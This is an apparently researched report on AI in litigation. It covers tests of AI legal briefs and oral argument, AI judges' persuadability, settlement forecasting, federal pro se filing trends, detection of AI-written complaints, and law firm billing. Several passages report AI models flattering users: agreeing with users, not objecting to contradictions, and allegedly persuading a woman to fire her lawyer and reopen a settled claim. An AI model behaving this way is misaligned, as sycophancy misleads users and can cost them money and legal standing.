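No study seems to have had real judges compare complete AI and human briefs blind. In Stanford's blind comparison, professors usually preferred the AI's answers, and Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) adds that they marked those answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than the human ones. But the questions came from students, and no one tried to rebut the answers.

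*BriefMe* (2025) comes closer to real advocacy by testing models on tasks involved in writing legal briefs, such as summarising and completing arguments. Another model scores the results, but it is a poor substitute for a judge if it misses legal mistakes. *BriefMe* found its scoring model more reliable than the human raters it tried, some of whom may have used AI. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that GPT-4o largely overlooked weaknesses that human examiners identified in answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, even though the model was given the correct legal analysis.

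A further experiment used AI models as both advocates and judges. Its researchers explain in the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* that four models of varying quality argued cases before AI judges 24,000 times. Advocates were randomly assigned to sides, so a preference for one advocate could not be due to that advocate having better cases. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, the researchers call the extent of the persuasion "striking" and warn that it favours people who can afford the best advocates. The result supports the view that an advocate's skill relative to the opponent's matters before an AI judge, but human judges may be harder to sway.

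A brief that human readers prefer may still win few extra cases. Suppose that 80 out of 100 cases would end the same way whoever wrote the briefs, because the law or the facts are clear. If a better brief raises the chance of winning each of the other 20 from 50% to 70%, the client wins four more cases in 100 on average. A blind test that asked readers only which brief they preferred could show a large advantage without measuring this small effect on outcomes.

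It is hard to tell from a single victory how much AI helped. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Help You Win in Court?* describes a self-represented litigant in California who used AI tools to overturn a $55,000 judgment on appeal. The tools may have made the difference, or the original judgment may have contained an obvious error.

Researchers could measure AI's effect on case outcomes by having lawyers write new briefs for closed appeals, with AI available to neither side, one side or both. Several retired judges would then rule for one side in each case, without knowing who had used AI, instead of grading the writing.

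### Unikowsky's Supreme Court test

Oral argument is harder to prepare for than a brief because the judges choose the questions. Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who thinks AI can already replace oral argument, argued *Williams v. Reed* before the US Supreme Court in October 2024. In *Automating oral argument*, he describes later giving Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the key precedents and some advice on arguing before the Court, and having it answer the justices' questions. He then made an audio version that combined recordings of the justices' questions with answers in an AI voice.

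Unikowsky concluded that the model would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. He found its answers clear, direct and grounded in the record, and it made several arguments he hadn't thought of. It invented no cases, which he attributes partly to the setting, since advocates are supposed to stick to material already in the briefs. He admits it misinterpreted a few questions. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, call the result striking but point out that the audio needed substantial editing.

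The test shows that in mid-2025 a model could produce good answers to difficult questions about a case. It is weaker evidence of how well a model handles a back-and-forth with the justices. They had asked their questions in response to Unikowsky's answers, not Claude's, and he left out a couple that no longer made sense. No justice could therefore press Claude on a weakness in what it had just said. Unikowsky also judged the result himself, knowing which answers were his.

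In a better test, former judges would question a model and a lawyer live, in random order, and rule on the case after each session. The same synthetic voice would read both sets of answers. Something similar has apparently been done in debating. *Choose Your Agent* cites randomised tournaments in which models beat human debaters, although debaters don't have to defend a written record.

Unikowsky also argues that models easily beat people at very hard questions on short notice, so he sees no reason why they should lose at easier ones. But their abilities have been uneven, at least when they play the judge. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of Supreme Court arguments to test models that predict what a particular justice would say next. Most of the models caught over 80% of logical fallacies in seven of the ten categories tested. But when the advocate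 switched sides mid-argument, which a law student would notice, they objected less than 10% of the time.

Human evaluators, including law students, still found the simulated questions very realistic. Such simulations could help lawyers who can't afford to hire former judges for practice. However, the models almost never asked hypothetical questions, which real justices often use to find the limits of an argument. A lawyer who practised only with such a model might be unprepared for hypotheticals, or for a judge who challenges any contradiction.

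Unikowsky expects judges to decide better if both sides use AI. In his example, one lawyer's argument rates seven out of ten and the other's four without AI, and both rate eight with it. The judge hears better arguments and is less likely to choose the wrong side because its lawyer was more skilled. That would be a benefit even though, as in the contest model, neither client would have an advantage. But he reports a consensus among lawyers that oral argument matters less than the briefs, which limits what any tool can change at oral argument.

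### What a case is worth

Most lawsuits settle, so a lawyer's forecast often matters more than a performance in court. In the standard economic account, each side compares a settlement with what it expects from a trial. Suppose the bakery is claiming $500,000 and a trial would cost each side $60,000, which the winner can't recover:

| Bakery's chance of winning, as the bakery sees it | The same chance, as the machine maker sees it | Least the bakery will accept | Most the machine maker will pay | Result |
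|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | $240,000 | $360,000 | Can settle |
| 75% | 45% | $315,000 | $285,000 | Trial |
| 45% | 75% | $165,000 | $435,000 | Can settle |

When the forecasts agree, both sides gain by settling because they avoid the cost of a trial. Disagreement prevents a settlement only when both sides are optimistic about their own chances, as in the second row. Even then, they can settle if their forecasts differ by no more than 24 percentage points, because 24% of $500,000 is $120,000, the combined cost of a trial to both sides.

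AI could bring the two sides' forecasts closer together or push them further apart. If both sides in the second row consulted the same accurate model and each moved five points towards the other, the bakery would accept $290,000 and the machine maker would pay up to $310,000, so they could settle. If they started from those positions and each side's chatbot made it five points more optimistic, they would spend $120,000 on a trial they could have avoided.

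Forecasts of court judgments may improve. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes a system that predicted judgments more accurately by having several models reason about a case separately and then discuss it until they agreed. But researchers can check such predictions only against cases that a court decided, and most disputes never get that far. A more accurate model also can't supply facts that only one side has. If the machine maker's own tests showed that the line never ran faster than 70 packs a minute, its lawyer will forecast a worse result for the maker than the bakery's lawyer does, until the test results come out in discovery.

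There is also reason to expect AI models to flatter their users. The simulated justices rarely objected when an advocate contradicted himself. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to training on human preferences, because it discourages models from disagreeing with the user. The Polish exam suggests that a model can overrate a legal argument even when nobody is asking for praise. Neither test measured what a client or lawyer believed afterwards, so the idea that flattering answers cause settlements to fail is still a guess.

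No good study seems to have measured whether AI advice brings the two sides' forecasts of a judgment closer together. Researchers could give volunteers the same file from a decided case, assign them to opposite sides, and pay them for predicting the judgment accurately. Some would work without AI, some would consult a model after disclosing their side, and some would consult it without disclosing their side. Each opposing pair would then try to settle. If forecasts moved apart only when volunteers disclosed their side, lawyers could avoid the problem by describing the case without saying whom they represent.

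### Permission and unrecorded knowledge

Some limits on AI advocacy come from rules and judges, and better models will not remove them. In March 2025 a self-represented litigant tried to address a New York appeals court through an AI avatar without asking first. Unikowsky reports that the judges were displeased, which had little to do with whether the avatar could argue well. He knows of no specific ethics rule against a lawyer reading AI's answers off a screen during a remote hearing, and he is sure that some lawyers already do. AI may therefore influence oral argument well before courts allow it to address them directly.

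Models also lack information that nobody has written down. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agents had learned what people wanted from interviews that took less than ten minutes, and they couldn't ask further questions. A longer interview might have prevented the mistake, but some preferences are hard to state. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues gave each negotiator a score for every term, and they acknowledge that real people struggle to assign such scores, especially when a trade sets money against something like safety. The bakery's owner may not know how much an apology is worth to her until someone offers one.

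AI simulations of judges also have gaps. Zhang and colleagues found that even the best simulator covered more than 60% of the broad issues that the real justices raised, but at most 41% of the detailed ones. A county judge may leave a much smaller public record of questions and opinions than a Supreme Court justice does, so local lawyers' memories of that judge could be worth more.

Similarly, a lawyer who has settled ten cases against the same firm may know whether its final offers are final. The car negotiations suggest that giving a model such information is not enough if the model can't use it. Newer models may be able to use it, but they would still need to be given it. No one knows how much this knowledge improves lawyers' decisions, and some of it may be wrong, since lawyers see only a few of a judge's cases and remember the surprising ones. A law firm could test this knowledge by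 having its lawyers write down their predictions about judges and opponents before each ruling or offer, which would also give its models a record to use.

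## Whether AI-written filings lengthen disputes

If opposing lawyers use up what AI saves them by doing more work against each other, as the contest model predicts, they should be filing more papers than they did before AI, which court records can test. But people who say that AI makes disputes longer may mean that courts receive more cases, that each case takes more work, or that each case takes more time to reach a result. These can change separately. For example, a court may receive twice as many cases, or twice as many papers in each case, without the cases taking more time to reach a result.

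Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied records of more than 4.5 million civil cases in the US federal courts since October 2004, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass lawsuits. They found many more cases from people without lawyers and more activity in the average case, but no change in how fast cases ended.

### More people suing without a lawyer

For nearly two decades, self-represented (pro se) litigants appeared in about 11% of federal civil cases. Their share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, the year ChatGPT came out (fiscal years end in September). It then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. These cases averaged 23,210 a year up to fiscal 2022 and reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025.

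Almost all of the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs. Their cases averaged 19,705 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in fiscal 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell from an average of 4,650 to 3,896 over the same period. Cases with lawyers did not decline, so most of the new plaintiffs probably would not have hired a lawyer anyway, although some clients may have dropped their lawyers while new clients took their place.

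To see where AI might matter most, Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The types with higher rates, which they call simple, include civil rights (51% self-represented), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The complex types include insurance, product liability and patent cases, all at 5% or less. After 2022 the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. This is consistent with an effect of AI, because writing the complaint is a large part of the work in a simple case. A patent suit also needs expert witnesses and long discovery, which a chatbot's draft does not replace. Shah and Levy report that 63% of simple cases belong to types that match one of the courts' fill-in complaint forms, although the courts also publish forms for some complex types, such as Social Security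 and wage claims.

An example from Vermont shows that a complex type can become simple quickly. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, after immigrants shared online instructions for asking the court to make the immigration agency decide their delayed applications. The author of one guide had Microsoft's Copilot draft the papers and recommended paying a lawyer $150 to polish them. Few people had brought such cases alone before, so Shah and Levy's method counts them as complex. (Leaving Vermont out lowers the national share by no more than half a percentage point.)

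### More activity in each case

A docket entry is one recorded event in a court case, such as a motion, a response or an order. Shah and Levy counted the entries in the first 180 days of each case, using the 54 of 94 federal districts that provide complete records. Self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 had 23.3 entries on average, up 38% from 16.9 before AI. Cases in which nobody represented themselves had 22.5, up 23% from 18.2.

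The total number of entries from self-represented cases in each court rose by 158%, a much more alarming figure. It combines the growth in entries per case with the growth in the number of cases. A rise of 158% means 2.58 times as many entries, which is roughly 1.38 times as many per case multiplied by 1.87 times as many cases. The same division works for the simple and complex groups:

| Self-represented cases | Entries per case before AI | Entries per case, second quarter of 2025 | Growth in entries per case | Growth in entries per court | Implied growth in cases |
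|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.9 | 23.3 | 1.38 times | 2.58 times | 1.87 times |
| Simple types | 16.4 | 24.3 | 1.48 times | 2.79 times | 1.88 times |
| Complex types | 19.0 | 19.2 | 1.01 times | 1.82 times | 1.80 times |

The number of entries per case rose only in the simple group. The two groups look more alike in the last column, which is derived from the others. The number of self-represented cases grew almost as fast in the complex group, but it started at about 12 per court each quarter, compared with 49 in the simple group, so the increase hardly changed the overall share. Immigration cases like those in Vermont may explain part of that growth.

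The 23% rise in entries in cases with lawyers is better evidence on whether opponents use up each other's time savings by filing more, because both sides in those cases can usually afford the tools. It does not show that clients pay more. If AI cuts the time each entry takes by 19%, lawyers can handle 23% more entries in the same number of hours, and if it cuts the time further, their hours fall. In the GPT-4 trial, students saved between 12% and 32% of their time, so the extra entries could have used up all of the time saved or only part of it. The count also includes judges' orders and scheduling notices, and it misses most of discovery and nearly all settlement talks.

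A rough estimate of the extra activity comes from multiplying the number of cases by the entries per case. If the figures for these 54 districts hold everywhere, self-represented cases now produce about 570,000 more early entries a year than before AI, and cases with lawyers produce about 1.1 million more. Cases with lawyers are so numerous that they would account for more than half of the increase even if their number had not grown. Most of the added entries therefore probably come from cases with lawyers, although most public complaints are about people without them.

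### The same time to a result

Delay is hard to measure in recent cases because only the fast ones have finished. Suppose half of all cases take six months and the other half take 18. Cases filed in 2020 have all ended, after an average of 12 months. Of those filed in January 2025, only the six-month cases had ended by December, so averaging the finished cases would give six months and wrongly make courts look twice as fast.

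Shah and Levy correct for this by giving every case the same amount of time to finish. They drop all cases filed less than 180 days before their records end, on 31 December 2025, including any that have already finished. For the remaining cases they calculate

share resolved = cases that ended within 180 days ÷ all remaining cases

By this measure, self-represented cases filed in fiscal 2023 to 2025 ended no faster or slower than those filed in fiscal 2015 to 2019. Cases with lawyers also showed little change.

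This result covers only the beginning of a lawsuit. If AI stretched a three-year case to four years, the share resolved within 180 days would stay the same. Shah and Levy also found no change within 365 days, but that window cannot include cases filed in 2025, when the big rise in entries began. The data therefore cover only the first six months of the cases with the most extra filings. The share could also stay the same if quick dismissals of weak new cases offset delays in other cases.

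More filings need not cause delay if people deal with each one faster. Lawyers and plaintiffs may be replying sooner, or judges may be working longer hours or spending less time on each document. Shah and Levy plan to test whether replies are coming sooner by measuring the time between filings.

The results of self-represented cases also changed little. Of those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, the share that the self-represented side lost in a judgment fell from 19% to 13%, and the share it won stayed below 1%. Because there are so many more cases, settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and many more people are getting something from a lawsuit.

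### Complaints that look AI-written

These figures do not show which litigants used AI. To find out how common AI use was, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers, through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. They used 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

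*The New Pro Se* flagged complaints as AI-written using its own measure instead of a commercial detector, based on sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that language models overuse. It compared complaints from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a mixed group of other cases under federal statutes, excluding complaints written on a court form. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases also ended earlier, with 47.8% over before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the rest.

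On this evidence, many AI-written complaints lead to short lawsuits, but a judge still has to spend time at the start deciding whether the complaint states a legal claim. The paper suggests several reasons for the difference. A model may add citations without adding the specific facts a court requires, easy drafting may lead people to file weaker claims, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a weak claim seem strong. The data cannot separate these explanations.

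Timing may also explain part of the difference. The analysis covers only cases that had ended and does not apply Shah and Levy's correction. Flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are probably newer on average, and a new case that has already ended is especially likely to have been dismissed quickly. The gap could shrink as slower cases finish.

Detecting AI text is unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) describes a study of complaints from four state courts. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing makes detection harder because lawyers reuse standard phrases and a narrow vocabulary, which leaves fewer signs of who wrote the text.

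The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found invented citations, since AI had almost certainly helped write those. They then estimated how many other filings were more like these than like filings from before ChatGPT. By this method, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The 2026 figure leaves out debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share among self-represented people in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, and that about a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI.

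Careful users who check their citations may write differently from the people whose filings were used to calibrate the detectors, so even this method could miss many of them. A single percentage from any detector is weak evidence of how much AI people use. A rise over time is stronger evidence if the detector's settings stay the same and it flags almost nothing written before ChatGPT, as in Shah and Levy's sample.

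### Other explanations for the rise

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy blame AI for a rise in self-represented filings that may have other causes. Shah and Levy call their work descriptive and do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. The first objection is that these filings began rising in 2021, two years before ChatGPT spread. In Shah and Levy's case-level data, which give somewhat higher figures than the court tables, the self-represented share did rise from 12.5% in fiscal 2021 to 14.1% in 2022. But it had also been 14.1% in 2019, so this looks like a recovery from the pandemic. It then reached 19.9% in 2025. *The New Pro Se* similarly found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose by less than 0.1 percentage points annually before ChatGPT and by about 3 points annually afterwards.

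Georgetown Law also points to financial hardship. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The same thing happened around the Great Recession, when self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, by the critique's count. Shah and Levy's district figures support this, since about 40 of the 90 districts they list had their busiest pre-AI year between 2009 and 2013.

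However, people sued over debts are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell. Hardship can also create plaintiffs, for example when people lose their jobs and sue their employers. If poorer plaintiffs were driving the increase, a larger share of plaintiffs should be asking the court to waive its filing fee. But *The New Pro Se* found that the share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Because there were many more cases, the number with a waiver still rose by roughly 30%, but the number without one rose by roughly 70%.

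The critique also offers a different reading of the simple and complex groups, which is that patent owners and investors are usually well off and can hire lawyers whatever happens to the economy. But the complex group also contains Social Security disability claims and unpaid wage claims, which people with little money often bring. *The New Pro Se* found that the self-represented share fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases and rose by only 0.6 points in labour cases. Poverty alone would not produce that pattern, although lawyers often take such cases for a share of the money recovered, so claimants have less need for a chatbot.

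Weaker federal enforcement is a more plausible partial cause. According to Georgetown Law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions by October 2025, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new cases and lost 70% of its lawyers. People these agencies would once have helped may have sued on their own. By September 2024, before the change of administration, self-represented cases were already more than 8,000 a year above their old average, so weaker enforcement cannot explain that rise. But it could account for some of the further 10,000 that came in fiscal 2025.

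Georgetown Law's last objection to the method is that AI detectors make mistakes. They often flag writing by non-native English speakers, and they miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. The one benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal writing. The Stanford result strengthens this objection. But non-native speakers also filed complaints before 2023, and Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from those years. Missed AI text would make the 18% figure too low. The counts of cases and docket entries do not depend on a detector.

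AI remains the best explanation for much of the rise because it fits the timing, the growth among plaintiffs, the spread across nearly every state and the extra entries in lawyers' cases. But nobody knows how many of the new plaintiffs would have sued without it, as Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He adds that people now use AI to write everything.

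The critique also objects to calling people without lawyers a burden, because they now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more often, and because companies file in bulk too. The critique is right that Shah and Levy's data show no clear fall in the quality of cases. But strong cases take up judges' time too, so a rise in workload does not imply that anyone was wrong to sue.

### Why cheap filings are expensive to answer

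A person can use AI to add ten weak arguments to a motion in a few minutes. The opposing lawyer usually has to answer all of them, because a judge may treat silence as agreement. At half an hour each and $290 an hour, answering them costs the lawyer's client $1,450. The judge then has to read both sides and rule. If the person responds to the ruling with another motion, the opposing lawyer and the judge have to start again.

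In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), lawyers who defend companies describe how AI-written filings lengthen disputes. Kristin White, who defends employers, estimates a case against a self-represented plaintiff can cost 10% to 15% more than a typical employment claim. She says these plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file more motions and fight harder over discovery. Minh Vu, who defends disability discrimination claims, said her team had received responses within an hour of filing. A plaintiff with a chatbot has little reason to drop a hopeless motion, whereas a lawyer paid a share of the winnings would drop it to save time.

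These estimates come from lawyers who suspect their opponents used AI but often cannot prove it. White also compares the cases with typical employment claims, so some of the extra cost may come from facing a person without a lawyer, which was already difficult before AI.

In one case, lawyers for the internet company Verisign and the domain registry ICANN asked for more than $210,000 for checking invented citations and answering what the judge called "bad faith" litigation. The judge awarded a little over $66,000, so a winning side may recover less than a third of what it says the extra work cost. The plaintiff appealed with a 456-page opening brief, most of which consisted of motions he had already filed in the lower court.

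AI may also lead people to reopen disputes that had ended. Strom reports that an insurer sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and pursue a disability claim she had already settled.

False citations also add work. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* lists five kinds. A database search can reveal two of them: a case that does not exist and a case name that does not match its reference. Someone has to check the opinion itself to catch the other three, which are a wrong page number, an altered quotation and a real case that does not support the argument.

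Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions on AI errors. It recorded two such decisions in February 2025 and 52 in February 2026. By April it contained more than 1,200 decisions, about 800 of them from the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By November the total had passed 2,000. The database includes only errors that a judge noticed and wrote about, so the numbers could rise just because people check filings more carefully.

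Penalties vary widely. A federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a judge who removed a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A lawyer for the insurer State Farm had to pay only $999.99, just below the $1,000 that would have required a notice to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. At least 24 self-represented people in the United States had also received financial penalties by March 2026, more than half of them since December.

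Every such penalty requires the judge to deal with a question unrelated to the original dispute. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of about 800 federal court opinions involving AI, found that 27% concerned the use of AI in legal proceedings, often scrutinizing AI-generated filings. Some of those opinions dealt with legitimate uses, such as software for searching documents in discovery.

### What judges say about AI filings

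Some judges say long AI-written filings threaten their ability to do their jobs. In September 2026, three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal criticised a family lawyer for what they called "AI slop". The journalist Joe Wilkins (2026) quotes their warning in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* that such documents cause "delay, annoyance, and expense to the other side". The judges added that filings that are hard to navigate can overwhelm busy courts. The lawyer denied using AI to write court papers. If that is true, the judges mistook bad human writing for AI output, and other judges who make the same mistake could overestimate how much AI writing they see.

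Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal raised a similar concern in October 2026, in a case where a self-represented man said he had used AI. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that the ruling identified no specific AI error in his filings. Griffin was more worried about long lists of irrelevant cases and legal-sounding text with no basis in law. She wrote that judges "will not always have time to explain at length" why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Shorter answers would also give litigants less reason to pad their filings.

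Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that other Canadian judges and tribunal members had described longer proceedings and more combative litigants. Her account conflicts with the unchanged case durations in US federal courts, but it is based on conversations, and Canadian courts may differ. A Vancouver lawyer said the courts there were already short of judges for other reasons.

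There is little evidence from outside North America. Charlotin's database includes cases from many countries, but a count of false citations does not show whether lawsuits took longer. Comparing North America with other places would be useful because in many countries the losing side pays much of the winner's legal costs, which should discourage people from filing weak motions just because they are cheap.

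Other judges, including the federal judge Maritza Braswell and many of her colleagues, find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that, despite some errors, Braswell sees better-drafted complaints and can often follow the arguments more easily than when people write alone. Federal judges have to read self-represented people's papers generously, which may mean searching pages of confused text for a possible legal claim, so a clear ten-page complaint can take less time than a confused handwritten four-page one.

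This could partly explain why more filings have not slowed cases down. It also means page counts and docket entries may overstate the extra work for judges, at least when AI has made the writing clearer. Nobody seems to have measured how long judges spend on AI-assisted and unassisted filings. Judges could record their reading times for a sample of complaints, which would show whether the Florida court's experience or Braswell's is more typical.

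Two cases reported by Law360 show how results can differ when people without lawyers use AI. Nan Zhong, a manager at Google, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before using AI to help him sue four universities over his son's rejected applications. He partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. In Ohio, a plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, which the defence lawyer suspects AI helped write. The court struck most of them and dismissed the case. The defence lawyer thought the plaintiff would have recovered something if she had been represented. Both plaintiffs created work for their opponents, but Zhong got a hearing he probably would not have had without AI.

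### Far from a doubling

Federal courts are still far from the two- to fivefold increase in litigation that Yonathan Arbel forecast. Shah and Levy found about 31,170 more civil cases in fiscal 2025 than the average before AI, an increase of 14.4%. Self-represented cases made up 59% of the increase, and other causes surely contributed to the total. Self-represented cases alone grew by 79%, which is closer to Arbel's range, but they started as only about a tenth of all cases.

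Self-represented cases grew by about 23% a year between fiscal 2023 and 2025. If that rate continued and the number of other cases stayed the same, total federal filings would reach twice their old level around fiscal 2033. Such a long projection is very uncertain. Growth could slow once most people with a suitable claim know that a chatbot can help them file it, or accelerate if better models let people handle complex cases without a lawyer. Arbel's estimate could therefore still be right.

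Some courts may reach that point much sooner. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that Colorado's federal court expects its civil cases to double in 2026. But petitions from detained immigrants are a major cause of the increase, along with AI-assisted lawsuits.

State courts handle more than 90% of American cases, and Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there because the rules are simpler and the fees lower. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings in state courts rose about 11%, from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Contract cases drove the increase, and a researcher at the National Center for State Courts said court administrators did not know whether AI was the reason. AI is unlikely to explain much of the increase, since self-represented filings in federal court had barely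 begun to rise by then. Contract cases also include debt collection, where companies were already filing in bulk before chatbots were available.

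## Fees, hours and hiring in law firms

Court records show that lawyers now file more in each case than they did before AI, but they don't show what clients pay. Law firms' revenue is a closer guide. At large American firms it rose by 12.4% in the first half of 2026, which Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes to record rate increases, strong demand and higher productivity. This suggests that clients aren't getting the benefit of the time AI saves, because if they were, firms that bill by the hour should be selling fewer hours or charging less for them.

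### More hours at higher prices

Law firms' revenue rose 12.4% in the first half of 2026, according to a Wells Fargo survey of more than 140 firms, including 69 of the 100 with the highest revenue. Their lawyers worked 4.8% more hours than a year earlier (LawFuel, *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026*, 2026). Realised rates, meaning what firms actually earn per hour, rose by 7.3% (Rubino, *Biglaw Is Riding The AI Boom To A Record First Half*, 2026). Multiplying the two increases gives almost exactly 12.4%, so about three fifths of the growth came from price and the rest from extra hours.

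Standard rates, the firms' list prices, rose by more than 10%. Rubino attributes a little of the gap between standard and realised rates to discounts, and most of it to work that firms have not yet billed or clients have not yet paid for. Unpaid work grew by 17.7%, and firms waited 8.5 days longer to be paid. If clients refuse to pay some of those bills, the rate increases will turn out smaller than they look.

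Other surveys show the same pattern. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms' 11% Revenue Jump Shows Resilience Amid Challenges* (2025) reports figures from Citi, another bank that serves law firms, and The Global Legal Post's *US firms see revenue grow in 2025 driven by rising billing rates* gives Wells Fargo's for the whole of 2025. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) measures worked rates, which are the rates clients have agreed to before any bill goes out. All the figures are growth on a year earlier:

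| Survey | Period | Revenue | Hours worked | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | First half of 2025 | nearly 11% | 1.1% | – |
| Wells Fargo | All of 2025 | 12.6% | 3.5% | 9.6% (standard) |
| Wells Fargo | First half of 2026 | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% (realised) |
| Thomson Reuters | First quarter of 2026 | – | 2.7% | 7.0% (worked) |

Law firms also had a boom before chatbots, during the pandemic in 2021 and early 2022. The 14.1% rise in profits in the last quarter of 2025 was the biggest since then, according to Reuters' *U.S. law firm profits leapt in 2025, but 'warning signs' loom*.

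The largest firms are raising rates fastest. In the first quarter of 2026, worked rates rose by 9.8% at the 100 highest-grossing firms and by more than 12% at the very largest, but by only 5.3% at midsize firms. Smaller firms have barely raised theirs. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes data that 8am collected from more than 60,000 small and midsized firms that buy its billing and payment software. Hourly rates stayed the same at three of the four firm sizes 8am tracks.

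A firm's total hours can rise even if AI saves time. If AI cut the time for a tenth of a firm's work by 30%, total hours would fall by 3%, and the firm would need about 8% more work to end up with 4.8% more hours. That work could come from new matters or from lawyers doing more on existing ones. Only extra work on existing matters would support the argument that opponents use up each other's time savings, and we cannot tell from total hours which kind of work increased.

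### Litigation compared with other practices

If opponents absorb the savings in litigation while clients keep them elsewhere, litigation hours should grow faster than the rest. Thomson Reuters divides hours by practice area, and two earlier editions, Thomson Reuters' *Q3 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025) and Thomson Reuters' *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026), allow a comparison over time:

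| Growth in hours on a year earlier | Third quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | 4.9% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Corporate | 4.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Real estate | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Labour and employment | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Tax | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| All work | 3.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Litigation had a small lead over corporate work in late 2025 and lost it in early 2026. Arvizu's (2026) *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis* reports that deal-related work grew at firms of every size in the second quarter, while the group of practices that includes litigation grew more modestly. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q4 2025 LFFI analysis* attributes the earlier pick-up in litigation, bankruptcy and employment work to more disputes, regulatory pressure and workforce problems, all ordinary sources of legal work.

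The expected split between adversarial and other work has not appeared, but this is a weak test because the categories are based on the subject of the work rather than whether it has an opponent. Corporate work includes negotiating merger agreements, and litigation includes sorting documents. The number of deals and lawsuits also changes from quarter to quarter by more than any plausible effect of AI. A better test would use firms' existing billing records to compare hours per matter before and after they adopted AI, for example on contract disputes of similar size and on similar wills.

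### Who gets the benefit of ten saved hours

Take a matter that used to need 30 hours at $250 an hour, where each hour costs the firm $100 in pay and overheads. AI saves ten hours. How the firm and the client divide the benefit depends on the fee:

| Arrangement | Client pays | Firm keeps after costs | Client's gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $7,500 | $4,500 | – | – |
| By the hour, same rate | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,500 | −$1,500 |
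| By the hour, rate raised to $325 | $6,500 | $4,500 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Fixed fee, unchanged | $7,500 | $5,500 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Fixed fee, cut to $7,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| By the hour, saved time spent on the same matter | $7,500 | $4,500 | $0 | $0 |

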